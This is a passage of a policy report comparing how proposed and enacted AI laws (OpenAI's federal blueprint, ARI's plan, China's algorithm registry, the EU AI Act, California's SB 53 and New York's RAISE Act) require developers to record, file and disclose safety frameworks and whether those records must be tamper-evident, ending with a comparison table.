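OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would make developers publish frameworks and reports with "appropriate redactions", hire an outside auditor every year, and let a government centre called CAISI test each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The parts of the blueprint on transparency and auditing don't propose a registry or a tamper-evident log.

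Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the developer would write the framework, write the report and decide what to withhold. The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but not whether its report was complete or its redactions fair. Khan suggests a fixed list of contents, a place to file the reports, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential full copy for the regulator. The confidential copy would also fix the main weakness in California's five-year rule, because the developer would no longer hold the only full copy.

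Khan also warns that the blueprint would override state laws on the same risks, even though many of the federal tests and auditors it depends on don't exist yet. If Congress overrode the state laws first, developers could lose their duty to keep unredacted frameworks before any federal duty replaced it.

The advocacy group ARI has its own plan, which Congress has not enacted. Developers would file their frameworks with a federal regulator, which would publish them in a catalogue. Developers would also report confidentially on how far AI had automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. Government examiners would inspect developers continuously. ARI notes that such inspections can reveal that a company never ran a test, which no log of completed tests could show.

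### China's filing system

China's registry is the oldest of these and the most widely used. Rules adopted in 2021 require companies to file any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, later rules extended this duty to software that generates images, sound or text, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots. They see the registry mainly as a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims, which helps explain why it covers thousands of ordinary apps and sets no threshold for computing power.

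A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. It files its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and an assessment of the algorithm's risks, and must also file any changes. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the AI Act sets.

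The regulator publishes part of each filing. Its lists of generating algorithms give the algorithm's name, the company, the product, the main purpose and a filing number. A separate list of generative AI services gives each service's name, company, province and filing date. It contained 302 services at the end of 2024. None of the lists includes the company's assessment of its own risks.

Companies have to display their filing details to users, so anyone can look up whether an app's algorithm or model is on the list. As with the EU's database, a match doesn't show which version the app is using. The regulator runs the lists, decides what appears on them and could remove an entry. It publishes new entries in dated batches. A reader who had saved an old batch could therefore notice a removal, but would have no signature or proof to show anyone else.

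### No law requires a provable log

The AI Act, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and China's filing rules don't mention Certificate Transparency or require an append-only log that outsiders can check. The AI Act comes closest in a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, about labelling AI-generated images, sound and text. It lists "cryptographic methods for proving provenance" and "logging methods" among the techniques that providers could use. The recital doesn't cover safety tests or decisions.

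Legislators and regulators have set stricter rules for other records. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, stockbrokers must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The EU's 2024 rules on electronic identity go further by defining a "qualified electronic ledger", whose entries courts must presume to be unaltered and in the right order unless someone shows otherwise. The EU could use that definition in a future amendment to the AI Act. The act already does not prevent companies from using a tamper-evident log to meet their ordinary duties.

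| Text and status in December 2026 | What must be recorded | Who keeps it | Who may read it | For how long | Must alteration be detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events in high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Authorities, on request | At least six months | No |
| AI Act, database; registration not postponed, ban on unregistered systems from December 2027 | Descriptions of Annex III systems | Commission | Public, except police and border systems | No period stated | No |
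| AI Act and Code of Practice, systemic-risk models; enforceable since August 2026 | Notifications, risk reports, incidents, key decisions | Developer and AI Office | AI Office; public gets a list and summaries | Ten years for model documents, five for incidents | No |
| California's SB 53; in force | Frameworks, release reports, incidents, internal risks | Developer and state office | Public for redacted frameworks and release reports, officials for the rest | Five years for unredacted text | No, but material changes must be published |
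| New York's RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Frameworks, incidents, ownership | Developer and state office | Public for frameworks, officials for incidents | Similar to California | No |
| US order of 2023; revoked | Training plans, weights, test results | Federal government | Federal government | No period stated | No |
| US order of June 2026; voluntary | Not public | Federal government | Federal government | Not public | Not public |
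| OpenAI's blueprint; proposal only | Frameworks, reports, yearly audits | Developer | Public, with redactions | No period stated | No |
| China's filing rules; in force | Algorithms, generative AI services, self-assessments | Internet regulator | Public for names and purposes, officials for assessments | No period stated for filings | No |
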